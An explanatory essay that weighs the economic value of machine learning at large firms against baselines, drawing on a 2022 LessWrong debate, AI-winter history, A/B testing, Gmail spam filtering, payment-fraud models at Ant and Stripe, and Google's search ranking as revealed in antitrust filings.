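# Machine learning in large technology firms: what its commercial use proves about its economic value

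## The claim that machine learning has proved itself, and how to test it

Machine learning is software that derives its rules from examples rather than following rules that people wrote by hand. To stop junk email, a programmer could list suspicious words. A machine-learning system instead starts with thousands of messages that people have already sorted into junk and genuine, and calculates which features separate the two. Engineers call the result a model. Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. These networks are long chains of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers, which a training program tunes until the outputs fit the examples.

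Commercial use of machine learning predates the recent excitement. The historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) that commercial cheque-reading machines began using a neural network from Bell Labs in 1996, and that home computers could run usable dictation software by the end of the 1990s. Deep learning spread after 2012, when the network AlexNet easily beat every other entrant in an image-recognition contest, including programs that specialists had refined for years. Large technology firms now use machine learning to rank search results, choose advertisements, recommend films, translate text, recognise speech and catch fraud. Many people take this record as proof that the technology pays. Sceptics answer that older methods already handled many of these tasks well, or that the firms owe their profits to something else.

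The claim has three versions, from weakest to strongest. The narrow claim is that machine learning repays its cost in some uses. The broad claim is that it does so across many kinds of use in large firms. The investment claim is that it does so widely enough that further investment is safe.

One well-measured success is enough to establish the narrow claim, but the broad claim requires a range of cases chosen without regard to their results. The investment claim is about future spending, and past returns are an uncertain guide to it because a sensible firm tries its most promising uses first. In conversation, people shift from one claim to another. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who worked at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared AI to electricity in remarks published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). He began with web search and advertising, which already ran on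 AI, then said it was hard to think of an industry that AI would not transform within several years. He was right about search and advertising, but their use of AI is weak evidence for his forecast about other industries.

### Net value

Before a firm installed a model it had some other way of doing the job, or could have had one. A shop can show everyone its bestsellers, and a bank can block any card payment above a fixed sum. The baseline is the best cheaper method of this kind that the firm could use in place of the model. Incremental value is the outcome with the model minus the outcome with the baseline, before the model's own costs. Taking off those costs gives the test for every case that follows:

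net value = (outcome with model − outcome with baseline) × value per unit − cost of building, running and maintaining the model

The outcome might be orders placed or fraudulent payments stopped, and the value per unit is what one more order or stopped payment is worth to the firm.

A hypothetical shopping site would earn $10 billion a year by showing every visitor the same list of bestsellers. A model that personalises the list raises earnings by 2%, or $200 million, and costs $60 million a year to run, so its net value is $140 million a year. The firm could truthfully announce that machine learning powers a $10 billion product, but anyone who took that figure as the model's net value would overestimate it by a factor of about 70.

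Small changes to the example can erase the profit. If the $10 billion is sales and the site keeps only 30 cents of each extra dollar after paying for goods and delivery, the gain shrinks to $60 million and the model just breaks even. Or if the site is a hundred times smaller, a 2% gain is worth only $2 million, and the firm would have to build its model for a thirtieth of the price to break even. Success at a giant firm is therefore weak evidence about smaller ones, even when the technology works equally well for both.

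The word "best" in the definition of the baseline also matters. Suppose a simple statistical model costing $20 million could have raised the site's earnings by 1.8%, for a net value of $160 million. The $60 million model still does much better than the bestseller list, but the firm would be $20 million better off with the simple model.

Jannach and Jugovac (2019), in *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems*, reviewed field tests of software that suggests products, news or films, and found reported effects that ranged from marginal to several-fold. They attribute part of this range to the baseline, the method each new system was compared with. Researchers at eBay once reported that a new method raised the value of goods bought through one part of the site by almost 500%. A later eBay team compared its method with a linear model that engineers had tuned by hand, and reported 6%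 more revenue. Jannach and Jugovac suspect that enormous gains are possible only where the existing method works badly. Where firms measured sales directly, the typical increase was between 1% and 5%.

Sometimes a simpler method works better. Google's personalised news recommendations drew 38% more clicks on average than a list of popular stories, but on days with a big celebrity story the list did better. In another news test, a more sophisticated algorithm raised the click rate by 35%, while moving and resizing the box that held the recommendations, which a designer could do without machine learning, raised it by 100%.

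A firm can also create value that goes to users as consumer surplus, which is the value they receive from a product beyond what they pay for it. If someone would pay $3 a month for a translation service and gets it free, the surplus is $3 a month. The formula above excludes this surplus because it covers only the firm's side. A full account of machine learning's value to society has to include it, but the investment claim depends on the firm's share, since users' gains do not repay investors.

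### The 2022 exchange on LessWrong

Most of these issues came up in a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where members often write about AI. In *Why hasn't deep learning generated significant economic value yet?* (2022), Alex Altair described being impressed by one research system after another since AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players of the board game Go in 2016. Altair felt sure that such general abilities must produce enormous economic value, but could not see where it was. Altair had expected products such as widely available self-driving cars, tools that summarise papers or laws on demand, brainstorming aids for writers and much better web search, but could not find them.

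The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen replied that deep learning was everywhere and that people had stopped noticing it. On a smartphone alone, Branwen argued, it did much of the camera's image processing, recognised the owner's face, chose videos and news, transcribed calls, translated pages, filtered spam, selected advertisements and forecast traffic for the route planner. It also helped to cool the data centres that supported these services.

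Another commenter thought the conclusion was probably right but many of the examples were inflated. The commenter accepted transcription and translation, and more or less accepted face recognition, but considered deep learning a "marginal value add" within larger recommender systems. Workable spam filters existed before deep learning, so the commenter thought it had improved them marginally at best. They also argued that the main techniques in phone photography came from outside deep learning, and that other kinds of machine learning seemed likely to forecast traffic well.

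Branwen had listed places where the models are used, while the commenter was asking how they compared with a baseline. The two could agree on which products use which software and still disagree about its value. Their dispute was also specifically about deep learning, rather than machine learning as a whole. If traffic forecasts rely mainly on an older machine-learning method, the credit for them still belongs to machine learning, but not to deep learning.

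The uses on Branwen's list were mostly public knowledge, since the companies talk about them, but the list included no estimate of what any of them was worth. When challenged, Branwen offered firmer evidence, citing the book *Genius Makers* for Google's purchase of about $130 million of Nvidia chips around 2014. The order shows that Google expected a return, but not that it got one. Branwen also pointed to the high returns on technology shares over the decade. A third participant replied that cloud computing and mobile phones had grown up in the same years, and that nobody could tell how much of the gain came from deep learning.

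The sceptical commenter's case was no better documented. The commenter had heard from developers they knew at Google that the company had tried to design applications around AI and failed. The commenter also said that systems against hacking and abuse still relied on human reviewers, but called this "hearsay". The verdicts on recommenders and traffic forecasts were worded as guesses. The commenter stated the verdict on spam as fact but gave no error rates to support it.

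The most useful figure in the thread came from someone who reported working at a large company, though not one of the very biggest. This person wrote that in recommendation, ranking and classification, large language models (deep-learning systems trained on huge amounts of text) often improved results by only 1–2% over well-trained classical models such as logistic regression, a statistical formula that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Even so, they said, this was a lot of revenue. The report is anonymous and includes no data, so it is weak evidence, but it shows how both sides could be right, because a marginal gain of 2% is worth hundreds of millions of dollars on a large enough product.

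Another writer in the thread argued that AI had succeeded where mistakes do little harm. An advertising system earns more by being right more often and loses little when it is wrong, and people used machine translation to get the gist of a text, seldom for formal documents. If that is correct, a long list of successes may all come from one kind of task, and we could learn little from them about work where a single error does serious harm. Chatbots now summarise papers and help writers brainstorm, so the thread's argument from the absence of such products no longer holds. The lack of measurement throughout the discussion is still a problem.

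### Income and the next AI winter

An AI winter is a collapse of funding and interest after a period of high hopes. Haigh recognises one, a two-decade slump that began in the late 1980s. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, also counts one in the 1970s.

In VentureBeat's *Salesforce's chief scientist says AI winters are over* (2017), Richard Socher, then chief scientist of the software company Salesforce, explained why another AI winter should not happen. AI was "now running in production", he said, and Google, social media companies and other businesses were seeing great returns. CodeAhoy's *AI Winter is Coming?* (2017) similarly quotes Andrew Ng as saying that, despite the hype, AI had enough real value to prevent a crash like the earlier ones. The argument is that earlier funders were paying for promises and could leave when the promises failed. A firm whose search engine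 or advertising system depends on machine learning would lose income by leaving, so some funding should continue.

So far the prediction has held. Senator cites corporate AI investment of more than $252 billion in 2024. But the expert-systems industry of the 1980s, which Haigh describes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), collapsed even though its leading example, XCON, was running in production, in Socher's phrase, and by its owner's account was earning great returns. An expert system is a program that applies rules which engineers have drawn from interviews with human specialists. The computer maker DEC used XCON to turn customers' orders into exact configurations for its VAX machines, and said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

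Upkeep was a large part of the reason. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Even if each cost a generous $200,000 a year, the total would have been under $12 million, so if DEC's figure for the savings was roughly right, its systems passed the net-value test. Most other buyers could not assemble such a team, and their software was of little use without one. The narrow claim was probably true of expert systems in 1989, but investors who relied on the investment claim lost their money.

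The parallel is imperfect because expert systems could not learn. People had to write and revise every rule, an expense that machine learning reduces. The funding also differed. Haigh stresses how much of the 1980s boom came from governments worried about Japan, whereas today's largest spenders can draw on their own profits. The programmer Tom MacWright, who quoted both Socher and Ng in *Remember the winter* (2018), saw a danger in having a few giant companies supply most of the money, because it could disappear if only a few people changed their minds.

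An AI winter can happen even if the technology keeps working. Bell Labs' cheque reader went on sale in the middle of one, about three years before attendance at AI conferences reached its lowest point. Senator points out that rule-based processing outlived the expert-system companies as an ordinary feature of database software. He distinguishes three ways for a boom to end: disillusionment, in which funding dries up; realism, in which expectations sink slowly to what the technology can do; and explosion, in which the technology meets or exceeds the hopes. Income from working systems is a good reason to think disillusionment is less likely than it was in 1987, but it doesn't show how much new investment is justified. A firm that nets $140 million a year from one model can still waste a billion dollars on the next, and the AI spending of 2025 and 2026 is far larger than anything Socher was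 considering.

### What firms measure and what they publish

Large firms have a good way to measure what a model adds. In an A/B test, they give randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compare the results. GitHub Copilot, for example, suggests code to programmers as they type. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how its developers test a new model by drawing a small random sample of eligible users and dividing them equally between the versions. Because users are assigned at random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the model. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. It reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and 100,000 or more experiments a year.

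These tests usually compare the product with last month's version, and seldom with a bestseller list or hand-written rules. A firm could try to estimate the total contribution of machine learning by combining its successive gains, but the Copilot developers decline to do this with their own results because each phase had different users, a different length and a different point of comparison.

A holdback comes closer to the total. It is a long A/B test in which a small group keeps the old system while everyone else receives the improvements. Holdbacks require engineers to maintain the old system and leave some customers with a worse product for months. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms tend to reserve them for their most important changes. *SQR* (2018), a paper on how to run online experiments, says that most teams run such tests for a long time and then end them without having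 learned anything. When a holdback covers many changes at once, it measures their combined effect, only part of which may come from the model.

Even a sound experiment may measure the wrong thing. Most A/B tests last between three days and three months, too short to observe the quarterly or annual results that firms care about, so they track engagement, which is how much people use a product. Engagement can move in the opposite direction from profit. Jannach and Jugovac retell a case from Microsoft's search engine Bing, where a bug made the results much worse during a test. Queries per user rose sharply because people had to search repeatedly to find what they wanted. In another of their cases, better recommendations on Google News attracted about 30% more clicks from fairly active readers but took those clicks from other parts of the page, so the site gained none overall.

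In a more troubling experiment, Facebook removed several quality controls, including those against clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. These users were more active on most measures after a month, but less active than everyone else after two years.

Such reversals seem to be uncommon. Most of the experts whom Sigerson and colleagues convened did not consider them a widespread problem, and thought the public literature exaggerates them because they make good stories. Microsoft looked for an experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none. In a review of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision to launch would have been the same after two weeks as after two months in 95% of cases. This is reassuring for a manager choosing between two versions. Calculating net value is harder, because it depends on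 the size of the effect as well as its direction, and the size can change over time. A change to notification badges at Pinterest raised daily use by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

Outsiders see only some of these results because the firms choose what to publish. Jannach and Jugovac observe that companies rarely disclose exactly how they profit from recommendations, and even Netflix's well-known estimate of $1 billion a year was published without a detailed explanation of the method. Many published reports of tests omit how long the test ran or how many people took part. The eBay result of almost 500% came from a single week, and it is unclear whether the system ever went into regular use. A paper by company researchers may also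 describe an idea that the company never tried on customers. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025), which covers 228 industrial papers, excluded work by all-industry teams that had tested their methods only on public datasets.

Failures are the largest gap in the published record. A firm has little reason to describe a model that it built, tested and dropped, and the information could help its competitors. These omissions can seriously undermine the broad claim. Suppose 50 firms try the same kind of model. Ten gain $5 million each, and the other 40 lose $2 million each. If only the winners publish, the record will contain ten true success stories, even though the 50 firms together lost $30 million.

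## Spam and fraud detection

Even the sceptical commenter on LessWrong accepted that spam filters work, and doubted only that deep learning had improved them much. Fraud detection is similar to spam filtering in that a program separates good items from bad ones, people supply plenty of correct answers by reporting junk mail or disputing charges, and a single mistake usually does little harm.

### A naive Bayes filter

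Naive Bayes, a classic spam-filtering method, classifies a message by combining the evidence from its individual words. A program first counts how often each word appears in spam and in genuine mail, using messages that people have already sorted.

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of genuine mail containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | 20% | 2% | 10 |
| prize | 10% | 0.5% | 20 |
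| Tuesday | 1% | 5% | 0.2 |

A message arrives that reads "Free prize Tuesday". If half of all incoming mail is spam, the odds that this message is spam start at 1 to 1. The filter multiplies them by the ratio for each word:

1 × 10 × 20 × 0.2 = 40

Odds of 40 to 1 equal a probability of 40/41, or about 98%. If the filter sends everything above 95% to the junk folder, this message goes there. A friend's message, "Free Tuesday?", gets odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, and reaches the inbox.

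The multiplication follows from Bayes' rule. The method is called naive because it treats the words as independent. But "free" and "prize" often occur together, so the second word adds less evidence than its ratio suggests, and the filter's probabilities are too extreme. The filter can still sort most mail correctly, because it only has to put each message on the right side of the threshold. It is a form of machine learning, though it uses no neural network, and it takes very little computation to run.

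Spammers can defeat the simple version by padding their messages with innocent words. Two more words with a ratio of 0.2 each would cut the odds of spam in the first example from 40 to 1.6, a probability of 62%, and the message would reach the inbox.

### What neural networks added at Gmail

Google's Gmail has used machine learning against spam since the beginning, according to Somanchi (2015), a Gmail product manager, on its official blog. In October 2007, Google (2007) quoted users who praised the filter, but this is weak evidence because the company chose the quotes. Dazeinfo's *How Google Leverages ML To Block Over 99.9% Spam Messages In Gmail* (2019) gives a more useful figure, reporting that Google claimed to block 99% of spam in 2012, just as deep learning was beginning to spread.

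In the same post, from July 2015, Somanchi announced that the filter now used a neural network to catch spam that could pass for wanted mail, and reported that less than 0.1% of the mail in an average inbox was spam and less than 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder. According to Dazeinfo, the share of spam blocked rose from 99% to 99.9% between 2012 and 2015. By those figures, the older methods stopped 990 of every 1,000 spam messages, and three more years of work raised that number by about nine. The neural network may not account for all of that gain, because Google presented it as a new addition to a filter that already performed at this level.

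Kumaran (2019), in *Spam does not bring us joy*, announced that new models in Gmail were blocking around 100 million additional spam messages a day. Google had built them with TensorFlow, its machine-learning software, and they caught spam that had been hard to detect, such as messages made of images. These messages were in addition to those blocked by Gmail's existing models and hand-written rules, which already stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware.

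With 1.5 billion monthly users, the gain was about one message per user every 15 days. The gain is also hard to reconcile with Google's other figures. VentureBeat cites an earlier statement that Gmail stopped 10 million spam and malicious emails a minute, or 14.4 billion a day. If 0.1% were still getting through, only about 14 million a day were left to catch. Either the volume of spam had grown about sevenfold or Google was counting differently.

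Google (2023) reported that replacing the part of the filter that converts text into numbers raised the spam detection rate by 38% and cut false alarms by 19.4%. A system that already stops 99.9% of spam cannot stop 38% more, so the first figure must refer to the text classifier alone or to a harder set of messages. The new component also cut the filter's use of Google's AI chips by 83%, a rare published figure for the cost side of net value.

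Google measured all of these gains itself and never used a naive Bayes filter as the baseline. The commenter who called deep learning's contribution marginal was about right in terms of the number of messages. But if each of the 100 million extra messages blocked each day would have wasted two seconds of someone's time, blocking them saves about 56,000 hours a day, worth roughly $200 million a year at $10 an hour. Most of that is consumer surplus, and Google benefits only if better filtering keeps people using its products.

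### How a firm decides whether to refuse a payment

*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the payments firm Ant International judges the risk of a customer's online payment. The system must reach a decision within 250 milliseconds. It first gathers details of the payment and the histories of the user, the card and the device. Retrieving the histories takes 50 to 60 milliseconds. A model then calculates a risk score, in 47 milliseconds on average, and another program combines the score with the firm's rules to reach the decision.

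The right decision depends on costs as well as risk. Suppose a fraudulent order loses a shop $90 of goods, while refusing a genuine order loses it $10 of profit. If the probability of fraud is p, accepting the order has an expected cost of 90p, and refusing it has an expected cost of 10(1 − p). The shop should refuse when

90p > 10(1 − p), or p > 10%.

At a 5% probability of fraud, accepting costs $4.50 on average and refusing costs $9.50, so the shop should accept. At 20%, accepting costs $18 and refusing costs $8, so it should refuse, even though four out of five such customers are honest.

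Refusing an order is more profitable than accepting it when the probability of fraud exceeds a threshold, which equals the profit on a genuine order divided by the sum of that profit and the loss from a fraudulent one. *Optimizing payments at scale*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, compares a seller of digital goods, whose margin is 60%, with a seller of physical goods, whose margin is 8%. If a fraudulent order loses each seller the cost of the goods, the formula gives thresholds of 60% and 8%. Dispute fees lower the threshold, while the risk that an offended customer never returns raises it. A firm can also ask for an extra identity check instead of refusing the order. Stripe estimates the expected profit from each option and chooses the most profitable one.

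False alarms matter because fraud is rare. In Stripe's *How we built it*, written around 2023, an engineer says that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and that Stripe's fraud tool, Radar, wrongly blocked 0.1% of legitimate payments. If 1,000 of a million payments are fraudulent, a hypothetical model that catches 80% of the fraud and has the same rate of false alarms stops 800 fraudulent orders and 999 genuine ones. At the costs above, the shop avoids $72,000 of losses and gives up about $10,000 of profit, so it is about $62,000 better off than if it had accepted every order. If a simpler model would have left it $55,000 better off, the hypothetical model's incremental value is only about $7,000.

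### Large payment models in 2025 and 2026

Several payment companies have recently trained large neural networks on the records of millions or billions of payments, then adapted them to detect fraud. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of such a model. Between 8 June and 14 October 2026, Ant International randomly assigned about 28 million payments to three systems. The first used XGBoost, an older machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, and the company refitted it regularly. The second used a neural network already in production, and the third used the new model. All three had the same limit on how many payments they could challenge or block.

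Fraud losses as a share of payment value were 37.9% lower with the new model than with XGBoost, and 24.1% lower than with the existing neural network. The LessWrong discussion lacked this comparison, which tested deep learning against a well-maintained older method on live payments and measured the money lost.

When a model blocks a payment, nobody learns whether it was right, because the payment can never lead to a customer's complaint. Ant therefore let all three systems score payments to small merchants for eight weeks without blocking any. Of the payments that later proved bad, the new model had ranked 29.8% among its riskiest 0.5%, compared with 7.4% for XGBoost. When the systems began to intervene, the new model reduced chargebacks, which are payments reversed after a customer's dispute, by 28.3% compared with XGBoost. The 95% confidence interval ran from 10.7% to 42.4%, so it is fairly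 certain that the new model helped, but uncertain by how much.

The company tested its own product and counted chargebacks on some payments for only 11 days, although chargebacks can arrive months later. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* contains the same dates and results under another model name, so the two papers are evidence of one success. They also give different sizes for the model, 93 million adjustable numbers in one and about 7 billion in the other, so its running cost, and therefore its net value, is uncertain.

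Another Ant experiment produced a real but small improvement. In *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers retrained two of the company's fraud detectors with artificial examples of fraud added to the real ones. Over 30 days on part of Ant's traffic, the retrained detectors caught 393 more fraudulent payments than the same system without the artificial examples and saved $9,738. At that rate, the yearly saving would be under $120,000, which might not cover one engineer's pay.

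The evidence from Visa is weaker. Yeh, Saini and colleagues (2025) report in *TREASURE* that their model was 111% better than Visa's deployed system at detecting abnormal payments. They do not disclose the measure, and they tested the model on records from late 2022, before it was in full production. A version trained only for this task was 96% better, so most of the gain did not require a general-purpose model. Visa Research reports in *TransactionGPT* (2025) that a second model significantly outperformed a production system.

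Stripe announced in May 2025 that a new model had raised its detection rate for card-testing attacks on large businesses by 64%. In card testing, criminals try stolen card numbers to find the ones that still work. The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, a podcast interview with Stripe's head of data and AI, gives the detection rate as 59% before and 97% after, so the share of attacks missed fell from 41% to 3%. The earlier rate came from Stripe's previous models, which had already reduced card testing by 80% over two years. The gain is large if false alarms did not increase, but the announcement gives no figure for them, and a firm can always catch more attacks by blocking more payments. According to Stripe's guide, Radar reduces fraud by 38% on average, but the guide doesn't name a baseline.

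### What the fraud statistics show

National figures have improved more slowly. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, states that banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal. Unauthorised fraud means payments that a criminal makes without the account holder's permission. Banks prevented 61.5p of every £1 in 2022 and 64p in 2023, according to Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023*, and 67p in 2024, according to TechRound.

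These figures cover everything the banks did. UK Finance's members credited the declines of 2023 to strong customer authentication, a rule that requires customers to prove their identity in two ways, for example with a password and a code sent to their phone. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank also found that the rule remains effective against the kinds of fraud it was designed for (EBA 2025). They reported that fraud was stable at about 0.002% of the value of payments in the European Economic Area in 2024, although the total rose from €3.5 billion to €4.2 billion.

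Criminals have also moved to a kind of theft that is harder for the models to detect. UK Finance (2026) reports that losses from unauthorised fraud fell by 5% in 2025, to £703.4 million, while losses from scams in which victims make the payment themselves rose by 19%, to £576.4 million. An unfamiliar device or a burst of attempts often reveals a stolen card, but in a scam the real customer pays from their usual phone. Total fraud can therefore keep rising even when a firm has an excellent model for stolen cards.

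### Why the value must be renewed

Spammers and thieves study the defences and change their methods. Google describes spammers who use invisible characters, or lookalike letters from other alphabets, so that a program no longer recognises a suspicious word. Han and colleagues traced one thief who changed cards after one refusal, then changed both card and device after a second. The third attempt succeeded, two minutes after the first. Other thieves make ordinary-looking purchases for a while to give an account a respectable history. Unauthorised fraud cases in the UK rose by 11% in 2025 even as losses fell, and Which? suggests that criminals may be choosing smaller payments to avoid detection.

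Retries also complicate Ant's result, because a model that stops more thieves provokes more new attempts. Ant assigned individual payments at random, so those attempts were spread across all three systems, and the new model handled only some of the retries it had caused. If it handled every payment, it would also handle every retry, and the benefit could be somewhat smaller than 37.9%. Some thieves will also move on to another company, which saves money for the first company but not for society.

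Some attackers now use AI themselves. In *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*, Bakouch, Stripe's head of payments intelligence, writes that attackers generate fake identities, documents and websites convincing enough to pass many platforms' checks. Two vendors of fraud-detection software, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, say in their foreword to UK Finance's report that criminals use deepfakes when opening accounts. All three companies sell defences against these attacks, so they have a reason to stress the danger, and none of them estimates how much of the total loss AI causes.

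Because spammers and fraudsters adapt, maintenance is a permanent cost. A filter that stopped 99% of spam in 2012 would probably stop less today, so newer methods may now catch more than the extra nine messages in 1,000 that they caught at first.

### How much a narrow task can be worth

Spam and fraud detection are narrow tasks, but firms perform them billions of times. Criminals attempted about £2.4 billion of unauthorised fraud against UK bank customers in 2025, so stopping another 1% of that amount would have saved about £24 million. Banks would have kept most of this, because they refund almost all victims of such fraud. A shop that loses $100,000 a year to fraud would save only about $1,000 from a 1% reduction, but it can buy fraud detection from a company such as Stripe, which spreads the cost of one system over millions of businesses.

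Older machine learning also accounts for much of the benefit in payments. Stripe began with logistic regression and later combined XGBoost with a neural network. When its engineers wanted to drop XGBoost in 2022, they found that removing it alone would reduce the share of fraud caught by 1.5%, so they redesigned the network first. Ant's test is strong evidence that deep learning can cut the losses remaining under XGBoost by about a third. The test had no group protected only by hand-written rules, so it didn't measure how much XGBoost had already saved.

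## Search ranking at Google

For years Google ranked its search results with a formula that engineers tuned by hand, and it came to dominate the market with that formula. It then added machine learning in stages. Search is a useful case because Google ran something close to a baseline without machine learning, at full scale and with real customers. The revenue at stake is also large. According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), Google's parent company took in $63.35 billion from "Google Search and other" in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a 1% increase in that revenue would be worth about $2.5 billion a year.

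Google long kept the workings of its search engine secret. Many details became public through an antitrust suit that the US government filed in 2020, accusing the company of illegally protecting a monopoly.

### How a query becomes a ranked list

The U.S. Department of Justice exhibit *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) contains notes from a conversation in which Nayak explained the search system to an expert witness and several lawyers. When he typed "james allan umass" into the search box, the system rewrote "umass" as "University of Massachusetts" and allowed for the spelling "Allen". It then had to find the pages that matched best.

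Google's traditional method resembled Okapi BM25, a formula that scores a page by the query words it contains and gives more credit for rare words than for common ones. For a page of average length, with the usual settings, each word of the query contributes

weight of the word × 2.2n / (n + 1.2)

where n is the number of times the word appears on the page. The weight is roughly the natural logarithm of the number of all pages divided by the number that contain the word. One appearance earns the weight itself, three earn 1.57 times the weight and ten earn 1.96 times. No amount of repetition earns more than 2.2 times, so a page gains little by using the same word hundreds of times.

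Suppose someone searches for "leaking tap". If one page in 10,000 contains "leaking" and one in 1,000 contains "tap", the weights are 9.2 and 6.9. A plumber's guide that uses "leaking" once and "tap" three times scores 9.2 + 6.9 × 1.57, or about 20. A history of tap dancing that uses "tap" ten times and never uses "leaking" scores 6.9 × 1.96, or about 14. An excellent article called "How to fix a dripping faucet" scores zero, because it contains neither word.

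The word-matching score is one ranking signal, a score for one property of a web page. Search engines combine these signals to order their results, and Google uses more than 100 raw signals. Search Engine Land's *The ABCs of Google ranking signals*, a summary of the trial exhibits, lists the main components of relevance as the links that lead to a page, the words on it, and how long people stay there before returning to the results. Other signals measure quality. PageRank, one of Google's oldest signals, still contributes to these by scoring a page on the links pointing to it.

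Google combines the raw signals by taking the logarithm of each one, multiplying it by a weight and adding up the results. If a signal counts links, going from 10 to 100 helps a page as much as going from 100 to 1,000, so a huge number is less likely to dominate the sum. These sums form a smaller set of top-level signals, which Google combines into a final score that determines the order of the links. Programs called twiddlers can rearrange the list afterwards.

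A system can learn a lot from its users without machine learning. Navboost, one of Google's ranking signals, records how often people clicked on each page after each query over the past 13 months, with separate counts by location and type of device. Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, testified that it "is not a machine learning system" and described it as a giant table. If people who searched for "leaking tap" last year often clicked on an article about faucets, Navboost would raise that article's ranking, even though nothing in the table represents what a faucet is.

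Clicks can mislead, because people favour whatever is at the top. Suppose the first result normally attracts 30 clicks per 100 searches and the second attracts 15. If the page in second place gets 20, it is doing better than expected for its position, even though the page above it gets more clicks. Nayak described an early signal that ignored this effect and would have kept reinforcing the existing order if an engineer had not corrected it for position. He also said that Google avoids simply predicting clicks, because they are easy to manipulate and a poor proxy for a good experience.

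Engineers still build most of the signals by hand, in the loose sense that they use regression, a statistical method, to fit formulas to page contents, clicks and the judgements of human raters. HJ Kim, another Google engineer, explained that this lets the company see what to fix when something breaks. Regression derives a rule from examples, so under a broad definition it is machine learning too. The practical difference at Google is that an engineer can read these small formulas, while large neural networks are much harder to diagnose.

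### What the learned signals add

Google began using RankBrain, its first well-known machine-learned ranking signal, in 2015 to help interpret unfamiliar queries. Nayak testified at the 2023 trial that RankBrain adjusts the scores of only the top 20 or 30 results and costs more to run than some other parts of the system.

DeepRank came later and relies on BERT, a language model that Google introduced into search in 2019. BERT takes account of word order and context, so it can distinguish "flights from Rome to Oslo" from "flights from Oslo to Rome", which a program that only counts words cannot do. Google's engineers found that they could break DeepRank's output into parts that resembled the traditional signals. They also found that results improved when they used both kinds of signal together, so deep learning supplemented the older system instead of replacing it.

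RankEmbed directly compares the meanings of queries and pages. One part of the model turns the query into a list of numbers, and another turns each page into a list of the same length. Training adjusts the model until a query and the pages that suit it receive similar lists. To compare two lists, the system calculates their dot product by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results.

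Real lists are long, but two numbers are enough to show the method. In this example, "leaking tap" is (0.8, 0.6), the faucet article is (0.7, 0.7), the plumber's guide is (0.9, 0.4) and the history of tap dancing is (0.9, −0.4). The dot product of "leaking tap" with the faucet article is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.98. With the plumber's guide it is 0.96, and with the history of tap dancing it is 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48.

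| Page | Word-matching score | Dot product |
|---|---|---|
| Plumber's guide | 20 | 0.96 |
| History of tap dancing | 14 | 0.48 |
| How to fix a dripping faucet | 0 | 0.98 |

The faucet article moves from last place to first even though it shares no words with the query. The method is also very fast, because a search engine can calculate the pages' numbers in advance and convert only the query when someone searches.

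According to the notes of Nayak's call, RankEmbed is very good on common queries but can do badly on rare ones. PPC Land, a news site about online advertising, reports the same weakness but also describes the model as particularly effective for rare queries. Both may be true, since comparing meanings should help with an unusual wording of a common question, but an obscure part number may never have appeared in the training data. PPC Land adds that Google executives testified that RankEmbed produced better results than earlier models with much less data. None of these accounts gives a figure for how much better the results were, so they are not enough to determine what deep learning was worth.

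### Why Google kept its hand-built formula

The blog post *Machines versus humans at Google* (glinden, 2008) gives an early comparison of learned and hand-built ranking at Google. It quotes the computer scientist Anand Rajaraman on a conversation with Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research. At the time, Google combined about 200 signals with a hand-built formula. Norvig reportedly said that the company's best machine-learned model was as good as this formula on Google's own quality measures, and sometimes better, yet Google kept the formula.

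Norvig suggested two reasons. The experts who had built the formula believed they could do better than a learned model, a belief described as hubris in Rajaraman's account. The search team also feared that a learned model might make catastrophic errors on queries unlike any in its training data. This fear can be rational even when the model does better on average in tests. If the model improved 999 searches in 1,000 by one unit each and made the remaining search worse by 2,000 units, people would be worse off overall, and a test on typical queries could easily miss the harmful search.

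The remark is third-hand, but if it is accurate, the incremental value of machine learning in Google's ranking was close to zero in 2008. This was because the hand-built formula was a very strong baseline, not because the learned model was bad.

Hand-built systems can also fail badly. Nayak recalled reports that Google had ranked a Holocaust denier's page first for a query about whether the Holocaust happened. But engineers are more likely to find the cause of a failure when a system consists mostly of signals they can understand.

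Google already dominated the US search market when it turned to deep learning. Judge Amit Mehta found in his August 2024 antitrust opinion that 80% of US search queries went through Google in 2009, and nearly 90% by 2020. RankBrain and its successors cannot explain a lead that existed six years before them, though they may have helped Google keep it or earn more from it.

### The 2020 quality experiment

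Mehta's opinion also describes a rare measurement of what good ranking is worth to Google. In a 2020 experiment lasting about three months, Google tested the effect of worse search results (finding 134). It measured quality by "information satisfaction" (IS), a score based on human raters' judgements. A one-point loss in IS reduced global search revenue by 0.66% to 0.99%.

Google's search revenue in 2020 was about $104 billion, so the loss over a full year would have been between $690 million and $1.03 billion. At the revenue rate of the third quarter of 2026, the same percentages would equal between $1.7 billion and $2.5 billion a year.

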